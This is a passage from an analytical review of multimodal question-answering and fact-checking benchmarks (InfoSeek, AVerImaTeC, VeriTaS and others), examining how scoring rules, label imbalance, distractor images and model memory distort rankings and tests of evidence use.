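| EchoSight | 30.9 | 37.2 | 40.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 21.4 | 28.3 | 21.9 | 21.9 |

On the repaired InfoSeek questions, IBA was 4.3 points ahead of ReflectiVA and only 1.2 behind Wiki-PRF, so selecting one good section with off-the-shelf components looks about as effective as the best trained system. On the original questions, IBA was 2.8 points behind ReflectiVA and 10.4 behind Wiki-PRF, and a designer would reasonably have concluded that training a model to filter evidence was worthwhile.

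This reversal must come from the edits, because the removed questions are missing from both versions. The new wording probably contributed more than the new answers. Ma and colleagues looked at 664 InfoSeek questions for which EchoSight had selected a section from the right article. Accuracy rose from 60.1 to 75.1 percent where the repair changed only the question. It stayed at about 44 percent where only the answer changed, although there were just 70 such questions.

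Clearer wording can raise a system's score without improving its use of evidence. With clearer wording, Qwen2.5-VL gained 6.9 points on InfoSeek, nearly as much as IBA's 7.9. If Qwen2.5-VL ran without documents, much of IBA's gain could also have come from questions that made the expected type of answer clearer.

The original ranking was not very stable either. *Ground Then Rank* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced IBA and tested it on InfoSeek's full validation set, before any repair. IBA already led ReflectiVA on that set, by 37.8 to 36.4 percent, under a scoring method that allowed more variation in wording. The order of the two systems therefore depends on the choice of questions and scoring as well as on the repair. Three researchers, including the lead author, worked on both IBA and the audit that favours it, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

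On E-VQA, the repair changed nearly half of the questions, but no system's score in the table changed by more than 1.2 points, and the ranking stayed the same. Evidently, a model can still be marked correct on some ambiguous questions. E-VQA's scoring accepts answers that mean the same as the reference answer, and many of the systems' errors came from retrieving the wrong article, which better wording can't fix.

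### Adding a second object to the photograph

Photographs in both benchmarks usually show one main object, which allows the image-only shortcut that RETINA was built to avoid. Ma and colleagues tried to block this shortcut by placing a distractor photograph next to the original.

In one version, the distractor belongs to the same category, such as a second lake, and the question gains a cue like "on the right". In the other, it belongs to a different category, such as a lizard next to a lake, and the question stays the same. Two control versions replace the distractor with a blank panel or a copy of the original photograph. The table shows how often the right article was the first search result.

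| Search image | InfoSeek (%) | E-VQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 43.1 | 12.8 |
| With a copy of itself | 36.9 | 9.9 |
| With a blank panel | 26.2 | 6.3 |
| With a distractor from the same category | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| With a distractor from a different category | 20.4 | 2.9 |

The first row covers only the questions used in this experiment. On all the repaired InfoSeek questions, the figure was 43.5 percent.

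More than half of the drop on InfoSeek came from the layout. A blank panel alone lowered the score by 16.9 points, compared with 28.4 for a distractor from the same category and 22.7 for one from a different category. For same-category distractors, the estimated effect of real confusion is 11.5 points when measured against the blank panel and 22.2 when measured against the copy control. Neither control is perfect, because the blank panel removes half of the picture's content and the copy shows the right subject twice.

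This first search also uses only the image. Without the cue "on the right," even a perfect image search couldn't identify which of two lakes the user meant. The drop shows a weakness in the design of these systems, but it doesn't show that they misunderstood the question.

Wiki-PRF's later searches are a better test because its model receives the question and can crop the image. Its final evidence included the right article for 48.3 percent of the original InfoSeek photographs and 52.3 percent of those with a copy, but only about 18 percent of those with either kind of distractor. The distractors therefore impaired retrieval even under these conditions. Wiki-PRF also used its cropping tool less often when there was a distractor, 266 or 212 times instead of 383.

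Accuracy fell along with retrieval. IBA went from 40.1 percent on the original photographs to 21.4 and 21.6 percent with distractors, and Wiki-PRF went from 43.9 to 23.6 and 25.9 percent. These scores are not comparable with those from the repair experiment, where Wiki-PRF got 52.9 percent of the number questions right. Here it got only 1.6 percent right on the original photographs, although the questions were mostly the same, so the scoring must have differed.

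People who received the right article answered 86.0 percent of the InfoSeek questions correctly with a distractor from the same category and 89.5 percent with one from a different category. Most of the questions were still clear, but some were not, such as one about a fern whose distractor, a photograph of a mountain, also contained trees. Joining two photographs side by side is also artificial, since a real photograph of two fish has one background and no dividing line. Everyday scenes with several objects, like those in CRAG-MM, would better show how often this confusion occurs in practice.

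### Whether unsupported answers reward internal knowledge

The Wright Brothers question suggests that unsupported answers could favour models that rely on memory. Suppose the evidence doesn't support the answer marked correct for 220 of 1,000 questions. One model answers only from the documents, gets 80 percent of the other 780 right, and scores 624. A second model gets only 75 percent of those 780 right, or 585, but gives 44 of the unsupported answers from memory. It scores 629 and ranks first, although it is worse at using the evidence.

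The closest thing to a direct test is Ma and colleagues' check of 100 of the InfoSeek questions they had removed. Accuracy was zero, so the systems gained nothing from internal knowledge on these questions. This result would be unlikely if the true accuracy were much above 3 percent, and answering 3 percent of the removed questions correctly would add only about half a point to a score on the full benchmark. In the systems tested, unsupported answers seem to have lowered scores without favouring memory. Such answers may favour memory more in larger models, which know more, and in systems with different instructions. *WikiSeeker* (2026), for example, prompts the model to use its internal knowledge when the documents lack the answer.

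Models can answer some InfoSeek questions correctly from internal knowledge. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Search*, tested DBAgent, a search system built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They took the questions DBAgent answered correctly after finding the right article, removed the evidence, and put the questions to the original Qwen model, without DBAgent's training. It still answered 35.1 percent of the InfoSeek questions and 32.8 percent of the E-VQA questions correctly. GPT-4o also judged that the evidence DBAgent found supported 85.6 percent of its correct InfoSeek answers, leaving about one in seven unsupported. Neither result separates out the questions whose reference answers are unsupported.

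A stronger model can gain more from memory. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) uses a different benchmark, which supplies evidence in stages and records whether a model answers before it has the evidence it needs. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 83.0 percent of the time, but only 58.8 percent if answers given too early don't count.

Faulty reference answers can also distort tests of knowledge conflict. Hong and colleagues, for example, counted the InfoSeek questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it. If the model remembered the Wikidata value that InfoSeek treats as correct, then switched to a different value given in the right article, it would be marked wrong for following the evidence. Their count doesn't show how often this happened.

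To measure the effect directly, a tester would need to keep the unsupported questions and score them separately. *Sufficient Context* (2024) offers a way to identify them: a language model judges whether the supplied documents are enough to answer each question. Each system would then answer both groups of questions twice, once with the subject's article and once without evidence. When given the article for an unsupported question, a system should report that the article doesn't contain the answer, so any match with the marked answer would reflect memory or luck. If removing these questions changed the ranking, the benchmark had been measuring the wrong ability.

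## Fact-checking tests that grade the evidence and the verdict

Fact-checking has only three or four possible verdicts, whereas visual question answering usually has many possible answers. A model that guesses the verdict is therefore often right, especially when one verdict is much more common than the others. The claim itself may also contain clues to the verdict. For these reasons, some fact-checking benchmarks grade the evidence a system submits as well as its verdict.

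### Verdicts without evidence

An early example is FEVER, a text-only set of 185,445 claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Their best system gave the right verdict on 50.91 percent of claims, but both the right verdict and the right evidence on only 31.87 percent. More than a third of its correct verdicts therefore lacked the right evidence.

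Later researchers trained models on FEVER's claims and verdicts without the evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that one of these claim-only classifiers scored 61.50 percent, when it would have scored about 33 percent if the claims held no clues to the verdict. The same kind of model scored 88.93 percent when it also received evidence. On another dataset, Liar-Plus, the claim-only model scored 28.74 percent and the model that also received the accompanying text scored 20.48 percent, because that text isn't really evidence.

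*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) introduced a symmetric test set that makes such clues useless. It pairs each claim with one sentence that supports it and another that refutes it, so a model that ignores the evidence can do no better than chance. Models trained on FEVER did worse on this set. Writing claims carefully also helps. On *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor to FEVER, a classifier that saw only the claim scored 58 percent, barely above the 56 percent for always giving the most common verdict.

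A large language model may recognise a claim without any training on the benchmark, so a low claim-only score doesn't rule out internal knowledge. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, gave Llama 3.1 only the claims, and it reached a verdict on about half of them. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that every model it tested beat chance without evidence, and that gold evidence added at most 20 points.

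Retrieved evidence can also give away the verdict, because professional fact-checkers publish articles about false claims and a system that finds one can copy its conclusion. Ullrich and Drchal (2026), in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, avoid this by discarding pages published after the claim, a principle they credit to Glockner, Hou and Gurevych's 2022 paper on missing counter-evidence.

In synthetic tests of claims with pictures, such as NewsCLIPpings, a program pairs captions with pictures from elsewhere, and the model has to detect the mismatch. *AVERIMATEC* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues showing that models can do well on synthetic sets by exploiting the similarity between picture and text, without checking any facts. Papadopoulos and colleagues had earlier built VERITE to account for a related bias, where a model needs only the picture or only the text.

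Factify may have similar weaknesses, since its labels depend partly on text similarity and models may have recognised where its "Refute" items came from. Running one model on the claims alone and another on image-text similarity alone would measure two more possible shortcuts.

### AVerImaTeC

AVerImaTeC, Cao and colleagues' own benchmark, contains 1,297 real claims, each with at least one picture, selected from 2,353 fact-checking articles. One annotator rewrote the claim so that it made sense without the article. A second turned the fact-checker's reasoning into questions and answered them, mostly from web pages published before the claim. A third, who couldn't see the article, gave a verdict based only on those questions and answers. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators revised the evidence and checked it again. Cao and colleagues dropped about 7 percent of claims because the disagreement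 remained.

In one example, a Facebook post from August 2020 claims that a photograph shows Kamala Harris with her parents and that she is not a black American. The verdict is "refuted", and the gold evidence has five items:

1. The picture was taken in 2016.
2. Harris's mother died in 2009.
3. The picture shows Harris with two supporters at a gala.
4. Harris has Jamaican and Indian parents.
5. A person with Jamaican or Indian parents can be a black American.

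Image-text similarity would be little help here, because a photograph of Harris with two other people fits the false caption well.

The date limit is approximate. About 5 percent of the claims had no exact date, so Cao and colleagues used the date of the fact-checking article, which may be a few days after the claim. Software also had to estimate when many web pages appeared.

Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a competition based on this dataset in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*. Teams could search the web themselves or use a knowledge store, a ready-made collection of documents for each claim. For the 352 test claims, the store has 116,860 images and text from about 511,000 web addresses. It leaves out fact-checking sites and pages dated after the claim.

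The organisers also added distractors from searches for other events involving the same people and from searches that replaced a name in the claim with a similar one, such as a different city. But they included the gold pages and results from searches for the gold questions and answers, so useful evidence is probably easier to find in the store than on the open web.

Leaving out fact-checking sites matters because some systems search for them. *REVEAL* (Tariq and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) added terms such as "hoax" and "fact check" to its searches and gave extra weight to sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. On the open web, this method could lead straight to a published verdict.

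### When a verdict counts

A system submits up to ten pieces of evidence and one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. The last also covers claims that are true but misleading. A judge model, Gemma-3-27B, compares the text of the submitted evidence with the gold items. If the text matches and the gold item includes an image, the judge also rates how similar the images are from 0 to 10, and a rating below 8 cancels the match. Evidence recall is the share of gold items found, and the final score is

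AVerImaTeC score = claims with the right verdict and evidence recall of at least 0.3 / all claims

The number of gold items therefore affects how much a system has to find:

| Gold items | Items found | Evidence recall | Can the verdict count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | No |
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | Yes |

Test claims have 3.11 questions on average, so one item more or less in the annotations can often decide whether a verdict counts.

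The rule counts the items a system finds, regardless of whether they justify the verdict. For the Harris claim, item 3 alone shows that the caption is false, but a system that found only this item would fail. A system that found items 1 and 5 would pass, although they don't show who is in the picture or who Harris's parents are. FEVER's rule is better in this respect. As *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification* (2020) explains, a verdict counts in FEVER only if the retrieved sentences include at least one complete set of gold evidence.

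The table shows four of the six teams that entered the test phase, along with the organisers' baseline. The number of claims is the score multiplied by 352.

| System | Evidence recall | AVerImaTeC score | Claims counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | 0.5358 | 0.5455 | 192 |
| ADA-AGGR | 0.4629 | 0.5369 | 189 |
| AIC CTU | 0.3251 | 0.3466 | 122 |
| REVEAL | 0.2771 | 0.2358 | 83 |
| Baseline | 0.1707 | 0.1136 | 40 |

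HUMANE beat ADA-AGGR by only three claims, which could easily be due to chance, but its lead over the baseline is far too large to be explained that way.

### The value of always answering "refuted"

Of the 352 test claims, 275 (78.1 percent) are marked "refuted". If only verdicts counted, a program that always answered "refuted" would get all 275 right without examining the claims. Under the AVerImaTeC score, it would get zero because it submits no evidence.

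Results on the development set, a smaller set of 152 claims for tuning systems, show how much this condition changes. There, always answering "refuted" would be right 92.8 percent of the time. Jung, Yoon and Park (2026), in *VILLAIN at AVerImaTeC*, ran HUMANE's system with different models, and Tariq and Kementchedjhieva report the same two measures for REVEAL:

| System | Right verdict (%) | Right verdict and enough evidence (%) |
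|---|---|---|
| HUMANE with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.8 | 63.4 |
| HUMANE with Qwen3-VL-32B | 90.8 | 53.2 |
| HUMANE with Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 42.1 |
| HUMANE with Qwen3-VL-2B | 76.3 | 27.2 |
| REVEAL | 73 | 30.3 |

On verdicts alone, all of these systems scored lower than a baseline that always gives the same verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B had the same verdict accuracy, but their scores differ when the evidence condition is applied.

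Tariq and Kementchedjhieva object that the condition treats a correct verdict as a failure when the system has only partial evidence, which obscures the system's practical ability to identify misinformation. Item 3 of the Harris claim supports their point about partial evidence. But REVEAL's score of 73 percent is weak evidence of that ability, because giving the same answer every time would score 92.8 percent.

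The evidence condition doesn't fully solve the imbalance either. HUMANE's published scores for each verdict imply that about 158 of the 192 test claims it got right were marked "refuted". A system that submitted HUMANE's evidence and always answered "refuted" would therefore score at least 0.449, well ahead of third place. The ranking reflects how well systems find evidence much more than how well they judge it.

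Separate scores for each verdict are more informative. REVEAL scored 0.30 on refuted claims and 0.00 on the 49 supported ones, while the baseline scored 0.08 and 0.29. If the two verdicts had equal weight, the baseline would lead by 0.185 to 0.15. REVEAL's designers had tuned its searches to find refutations, using a development set with only about four supported claims. Ullrich and Drchal, whose AIC CTU system came third, also criticise the imbalance and call the overall score problematic for systems meant for real use.

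In the original paper, Cao and colleagues also gave models the gold evidence directly. Always answering "refuted" would score 0.78 overall but get every supported claim wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.82, only about four points higher, but was right on 92 percent of the supported claims. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also scored 0.78, but was right on 47 percent of the supported claims.

A run without any search scored 0.02, which Cao and colleagues take as a sign of how important retrieval is. But a correct verdict without matching evidence counts as wrong, so the score doesn't show how often the model could reach the right verdict from memory. Measuring that would require giving the model only the claim and its picture, and scoring the verdict alone.

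### How well the judge recognises good evidence

The gold items are one way to check a claim, and there may be others. When a second group of annotators worked on 100 of the claims, their questions and answers covered 74.7 percent of the original ones. A system could also find sound evidence that isn't in the gold set. The low threshold of 0.3 allows for some of this, but a system that reached the right verdict with entirely different evidence would still fail.

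The judge model also adds errors. Cao and colleagues asked the competing teams to rate evidence for 100 claims by how fully it covered the gold evidence, with two teams rating each claim. The correlation between human raters was 0.50, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings, but between the judge and the human raters it was only 0.31.

Human ratings of HUMANE's evidence had a correlation of just 0.06 with the judge's scores. HUMANE submitted only text, while some gold items also included the claim's picture. The human raters often considered it unnecessary to submit that picture again, but the judge may have treated its absence as a mismatch. If so, HUMANE, the best system, was probably even better at finding evidence than its score suggests.

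The raters also rated AIC CTU's evidence higher on average than ADA-AGGR's, 3.84 against 3.5 out of 5, although the judge had scored AIC CTU much lower on evidence recall across the full test set. The raters saw only a small sample, chosen to include a wide range of the judge's scores, so these averages may not represent either team's evidence as a whole.

The way a system writes up its evidence matters too. Ullrich and Drchal tried three formats on the development set:

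| Format of the evidence | Evidence recall | AVerImaTeC score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Question and answer | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Full statement | 0.35 | 0.38 |

Adding the question to each answer raised the score by eight points, or about 12 claims. Part of this gain is fair, because nearly a fifth of the gold answers on this set are just "yes" or "no", which mean nothing without the question. But the gain is larger than HUMANE's lead over ADA-AGGR on the test set, and it came without any improvement in search.

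### Text about pictures

About 62 percent of AVerImaTeC's questions concern an image, but only 1.6 percent of the answers are images, or about 16 answers in the test set. Annotators found more than half of all answers through image search, usually by finding a web page with the same picture and taking a date, place or name from its text. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a system can find text about the claim's picture, and barely tests whether it can use a retrieved picture as evidence.

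HUMANE came first with only text in its submitted evidence, although it also retrieved and analysed images. AIC CTU, another leading system, searched with the claim's image but gave its model only the text from the pages it found, leaving out the retrieved images to avoid confusing the model.

Retrieved images may not help models even when a benchmark includes more of them. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) tested models on MOCHEG, a dataset of real claims with text and image evidence. Adding the gold images to the text lowered every model's performance. The images may have distracted the models, or the text may already have revealed the verdict, since Cao and colleagues list MOCHEG among the datasets with leaked evidence.

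### Removing and swapping the evidence

A high AVerImaTeC score shows that a system often submits matching evidence and the right verdict for the same claim, but not that the evidence led to the verdict. A model could recognise the Harris photograph, return "refuted" from memory, and still submit the retrieved pages as evidence.

A model can also produce evidence from memory. In the run without search, the model produced a few accurate evidence items, typically about places or events in a picture, and Cao and colleagues suggest those pictures were in its training data. AIC CTU has a model write questions and answers from the claim and the retrieved documents. HUMANE first produces reports on the documents, then has a model write the questions and answers from the claim and those reports. Cao and colleagues write that it is unclear whether these answers come from the documents or from the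 model's internal knowledge.

One way to test whether a model relies on the evidence is to remove it, as *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does for text claims. A model gives a verdict and cites the sentences that justify it. The researchers remove those sentences, ask again, and repeat this four times. They use only claims marked as supported or refuted, so a model that relied entirely on the evidence should switch to "not enough evidence" once nothing relevant remains. The table shows how often models gave the originally correct verdict on FEVER, calculated from the paper's accuracy and retention figures.

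| Model | All evidence (%) | After one removal (%) | After four removals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2 | 39.3 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 20.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to abstain | 95.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on internal knowledge than on the evidence. That seems too strong, at least for Gemini, which had almost stopped giving verdicts by the fourth removal. Some verdicts after the first removal may also have been justified, because the remaining text could still contain evidence the model hadn't cited.

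The fine-tuned Llama is the clearest case of high accuracy without dependence on evidence, because it had the highest accuracy in the table and its verdicts hardly changed when the evidence was removed. Memory may not be the only reason, since its training apparently included only supported and refuted claims and so didn't teach it to abstain. The version in the last row was trained on examples with the evidence removed. It reliably detects missing evidence, but this doesn't prove that it would follow evidence pointing the other way.

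Bakke and Heggelund came closer to changing the evidence. They had a model write supporting, refuting or neutral documents for each claim and used these to search for real evidence. About half of the evidence retrieved with each type of document was unique to that type, yet the final verdicts were largely stable. The system may not have used the differing evidence, or that evidence may have pointed to the same verdict.

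A swap avoids this ambiguity by making the evidence point to the opposite verdict. FEVER's symmetric test set does this for text, and the same design would work for AVerImaTeC. For the Harris photograph, a tester could write a second claim about who is in the picture and pair both claims with both versions of the evidence:

| Claim about the picture | Original evidence: Harris is with supporters | Altered evidence: Harris is with her parents |
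|---|---|---|
| It shows Harris with her parents | Refuted | Supported |
| It shows Harris with supporters | Supported | Refuted |

A model that ignored the evidence or always answered "refuted" would give the same verdict across each row and get at most half of the verdicts right. As with other planted evidence, the tester would also have to change related items, such as the date of the mother's death, and tell the model to judge only by the supplied evidence.

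Cao and colleagues call for separating a model's internal knowledge from retrieved evidence more rigorously, but the shared task didn't include a test that swaps the evidence. *Cited but Unused* (2026) ran a similar test on text question answering by replacing the answer in every retrieved passage. An automatic checker that compared the model's answers with the passages did no better than chance at identifying the answers that came from memory. A judge that only checks whether evidence matches a gold list has even less information about where a verdict came from.

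In a system like HUMANE, the tester should make the swap both in the retrieved documents, to test the whole system, and in the questions and answers, to test only the final verdict. If the verdict follows the altered answers but not the altered documents, the model is probably still writing the original information into its answers, either from its internal knowledge or from a document that the tester failed to change.

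## Fact-checking claims newer than the model

Some fact-checking benchmarks use only claims dated after the model's knowledge cutoff, when its training data end, so the model cannot have memorised the verdicts. AVerImaTeC's recent test split and LiveVQA's news questions are also designed to produce low scores when the model is given no evidence.

A model's stated cutoff only roughly marks where its knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) looks for the dates at which a model's answers to questions about recent events get worse. For Gemma-3-27B, it found two, February 2023 and May 2024, while Google gives the cutoff as August 2024. Models also differ in how often they decline to answer questions about events after their cutoff. Gemma-3-27B declined 46.1 percent of them, while the 4-billion-parameter version declined only 12.6 percent and so guessed far more often.

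### Older and newer claims

*DEFAME* (2024) introduced ClaimReview2024+, a set of 300 claims that fact-checkers reviewed after GPT-4o's cutoff of October 2023. Nearly half include an image. Without evidence, GPT-4o got 35.2 percent right, compared with 62.1 percent on AVeriTeC, an older set of text claims. With DEFAME, a system that lets the model search for text and images, it got 69.7 percent right on ClaimReview2024+ and 70.5 percent on AVeriTeC.

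The fall from 62.1 to 35.2 percent may not be due only to the loss of memorised verdicts, because the two sets also contain different mixes of verdicts. Always answering "refuted" would score 61 percent on AVeriTeC and 43 percent on ClaimReview2024+, so a model could lose 18 points without having memorised any verdicts. The effect of search is better evidence of memorisation, since search added 34.5 points on the new claims and only 8.4 on the old ones.

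Xiao, Han and colleagues (2025) avoided the uneven mix in *XFacta* by collecting 1,200 real and 1,200 fake posts from X, all with images and dated between January 2024 and April 2025. They compared GPT-4o's accuracy on XFacta with its accuracy on samples from three older datasets. The last column uses the formula from the MRAG-Bench comparison.

| Dataset | No evidence (%) | With evidence (%) | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
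|---|---|---|---|---|
| XFacta | 70.5 | 89.5 | 19.0 | 64% |
| VERITE | 80.1 | 91.9 | 11.8 | 59% |
| Snopes and Reuters | 91.9 | 96.7 | 4.8 | 59% |
| NewsCLIPpings | 80.7 | 89.5 | 8.8 | 46% |

As Xiao and colleagues point out, evidence brought the largest gain in percentage points on XFacta, but it removed a similar share of the errors on two of the older sets. The gain was larger mainly because GPT-4o made more errors on the new posts without evidence, which is the purpose of using fresh claims.

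Without evidence, GPT-4o still reached 70.5 percent accuracy, well above the 50 percent expected from guessing. It labeled 90 percent of the fake posts fake, but also about half of the real ones, so much of its success on fakes came from a tendency to label posts fake when it couldn't confirm them. Evidence raised its accuracy on real posts from 51 to 98 percent but lowered it on fake ones from 90 to 81 percent. Xiao and colleagues trace many of the new errors to posts that attach the wrong picture to a true story, because a text search confirms the story but doesn't check the picture.

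Earlier studies of text claims disagree about whether accuracy falls at the cutoff. Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, found no sudden drop for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 after the September 2021 cutoff. They suggest that later training on human feedback may have added newer knowledge. But the claims they tested ended in 2022, and their main curve was a one-year rolling average, which would blur a sudden drop.

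Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, found that models' F1 scores were lower for true claims from 2024 than for older ones, but higher for false claims. The mix of true and false claims could produce this pattern by itself, without any change in the models' ability. The sample had 25 true and 25 false claims for each year from 2013 to 2023, but 30 true and 470 false claims for 2024. A model that judged 70 percent of both true and false claims correctly, regardless of year, would have an F1 of 0.70 for both verdicts on the older claims. On the 2024 claims, it would correctly accept 21 true claims but wrongly accept 141 false ones, so its F1 for true claims would fall to 0.22. Its F1 for false claims would rise to 0.81.

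In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o was more accurate on claims from after its cutoff (80.45 percent) than on claims from before it (72.57 percent). GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43 percent of their claims, so the claims it did judge may differ between the two periods. Saju and colleagues warn that a new claim may be about an old event, and that models may judge claims by their wording.

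### VeriTaS

VeriTaS (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to keep including claims newer than the models it tests. It contains 25,000 claims in 54 languages from 104 professional fact-checking organisations, along with 8,692 images and 5,334 videos. There are 1,000 claims for each quarter from the start of 2020 to the start of 2026, and the researchers have committed to adding a new set every quarter until at least the end of 2028.

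An automated process builds each set by collecting published fact-checks, finding the original posts and their media, and rewriting each claim so that it makes sense alone and doesn't reveal the verdict. Four language models then read the fact-checking article and score the claim from −1 to 1 on up to three properties: whether its pictures and videos appear in the right context, whether its text is true, and whether it leaves out something important. The lowest score becomes the overall score. A score near −1 means the claim is unacceptable as presented, a score near 1 means it is sound, and 0 means there isn't enough evidence to decide. When people scored 204 claims, they agreed with the automated verdict on 97.5 percent of them, comparing only these three outcomes rather than exact scores.

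Fact-checkers rarely review true claims, and only about 0.3 percent of the reviews yielded one. To balance the benchmark, language models rewrite false claims into true ones, using the fact-checker's explanation and keeping the original media. Half of the benchmark's claims are true, and nearly all of those were rewritten from false ones.

The main measure is mean squared error, the average of (model's score − marked score)². Scoring a false claim 1 instead of −1 gives a squared error of 4 for that claim, while answering 0 every time gives a mean squared error of about 1.

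Rothermel and colleagues tested eight models without search on 100 claims from each quarter. They report that the average error rose from about 0.6 before the cutoff to above 0.8 after it, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. The size of the increase is less certain than the increase itself. The eight models' average error was 0.49 over the whole period, including later claims, so 0.6 seems too high for the earlier claims alone.

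Claims may also have become harder over time. By the end of 2025, more than a quarter of the fact-checked claims involved AI-generated media. Rothermel and colleagues rule out the growing share of videos as the cause of the rising error, because error also rose on text-only claims. The models have different cutoff dates, and every model did worse after its own. A steady rise in difficulty could also produce this pattern, so stronger evidence of a cutoff effect would be a jump in one model's error in a quarter when models with later cutoffs showed none.

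### Right answers without a search

The claims in the newest quarter are more recent than every tested model's cutoff. The error columns below show mean squared error. For accuracy, a verdict is counted as right if it falls in the correct third of the scale.

| Model | Error, 2020–2026, no search | Error, early 2026, no search | Error, early 2026, with search | Accuracy, early 2026, no search (%) | Accuracy, early 2026, with search (%) |
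|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.363 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 62.2 | 89.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.334 | 0.632 | 0.275 | 81.4 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.309 | 0.636 | 0.388 | 81.1 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.520 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 42.0 | 77.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.565 | 0.826 | 0.841 | 45.3 | 59.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 81.1 percent of these claims correctly without evidence. Fresh claims were meant to keep this score low, but they didn't for this model. Its two accuracies imply that it was right both with and without search on at least 64 percent of the claims. Like the 95 questions in the 200-question example, those claims don't show whether the model used what it found.

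Gemini 3.1 Pro's tendency to call claims false explains part of this. Without search, its error was 0.049 on the false claims and 1.210 on the true ones. But calling every claim false would score about 50 percent. Even if the model got every false claim right, it must also have got roughly 62 percent of the true ones right.

The models may have got those answers from the style of the rewritten claims. Rothermel and colleagues tried to prevent this by discarding the 23.1 percent of rewrites that a model judged not worth sharing in the way real claims are. They also compared 147 original true claims with 300 rewritten ones. GPT-5.2 got 71.4 percent of the originals and 66.3 percent of the rewrites right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 88.4 and 83.7 percent. If style revealed the answers, the models should have done better on the rewrites than on the originals. By squared error, however, GPT-5.2 did somewhat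 better on the rewrites, at 0.460 against 0.577.

This is reasonable evidence that models that haven't been fine-tuned don't exploit the style much. Rothermel and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuned model still might. A direct test would be to train a classifier on claims from earlier quarters without showing it any evidence, since classifiers that saw only the claims exposed the clues in FEVER.

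Rewriting a claim could also make it depend on an older fact. Suppose a post from 2026 presents a photograph of a 2019 flood as new. The corrected claim, still dated 2026, would be that the photograph shows the 2019 flood, an event that may well be covered in a model's training data.

### Measuring what a model already knew

In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens to claims in general. Their dataset, ClaimReview2025Q4, contains 901 English claims published between October and December 2025. Of their six models, GPT-5.2 had the latest known cutoff, August 2025. They call a claim contaminated for a model if the model's internal knowledge already contains enough of the evidence that human fact-checkers used.

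Their test has three steps:

1. They give the model only the text of the claim and ask it to write a fact-checking article.
2. GPT-4o mini extracts short statements of evidence from this article and from the human fact-checker's article.
3. A program pairs the model's statements with the human ones, using each statement at most once, and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity.

The score is

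contamination score = (highest total similarity of the pairs) / (number of human evidence items).

One of the claims is that an English town cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. Fact-checkers reviewed it in December 2025, but the event took place in Scarborough in 2022. Suppose the human article contains three items of evidence and the model's article contains three statements. The similarities below and the item about the photograph are invented.

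| Model's statement | Human: Scarborough cancelled its 2022 display | Human: officials feared distressing a walrus | Human: the photograph in the post shows another town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarborough called off its fireworks in 2022 | **0.90** | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| The town wanted to protect a visiting walrus | 0.80 | **0.75** | 0.10 |
| Walruses normally live in the Arctic | 0.20 | 0.40 | **0.21** |

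The best pairing, in bold, totals 1.86, which divided by three gives a score of 0.62. This is above the threshold of 0.6, so the program flags the claim, even though the model's article contains nothing about the photograph. Without the irrelevant sentence about the Arctic, the score would be 1.65 / 3, or 0.55, and the claim would pass as new.

He and colleagues measured similarity with METEOR, which mainly compares words, and two embedding models, which compare meanings. They treated a claim as potentially contaminated only if its METEOR score reached 0.25 and both embedding scores reached 0.6.

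The share of claims that met this standard ranged from 17.09 percent for GPT-5.2 to 29.30 percent for Qwen3.5-122B. Qwen's cutoff is unknown, so the claims may not be newer than that model. Among the four models with known cutoffs, GPT-4o mini had the highest share, at 22.97 percent.

Oddly, more claims counted as contaminated for GPT-4o mini, whose training data end two years before the claims, than for GPT-5.2, whose data end about a month before them. Most of the difference comes from METEOR, which flagged 32.5 percent of the claims for GPT-4o mini and 22.3 percent for GPT-5.2. The score evidently depends on how a model phrases its article as well as on its knowledge.

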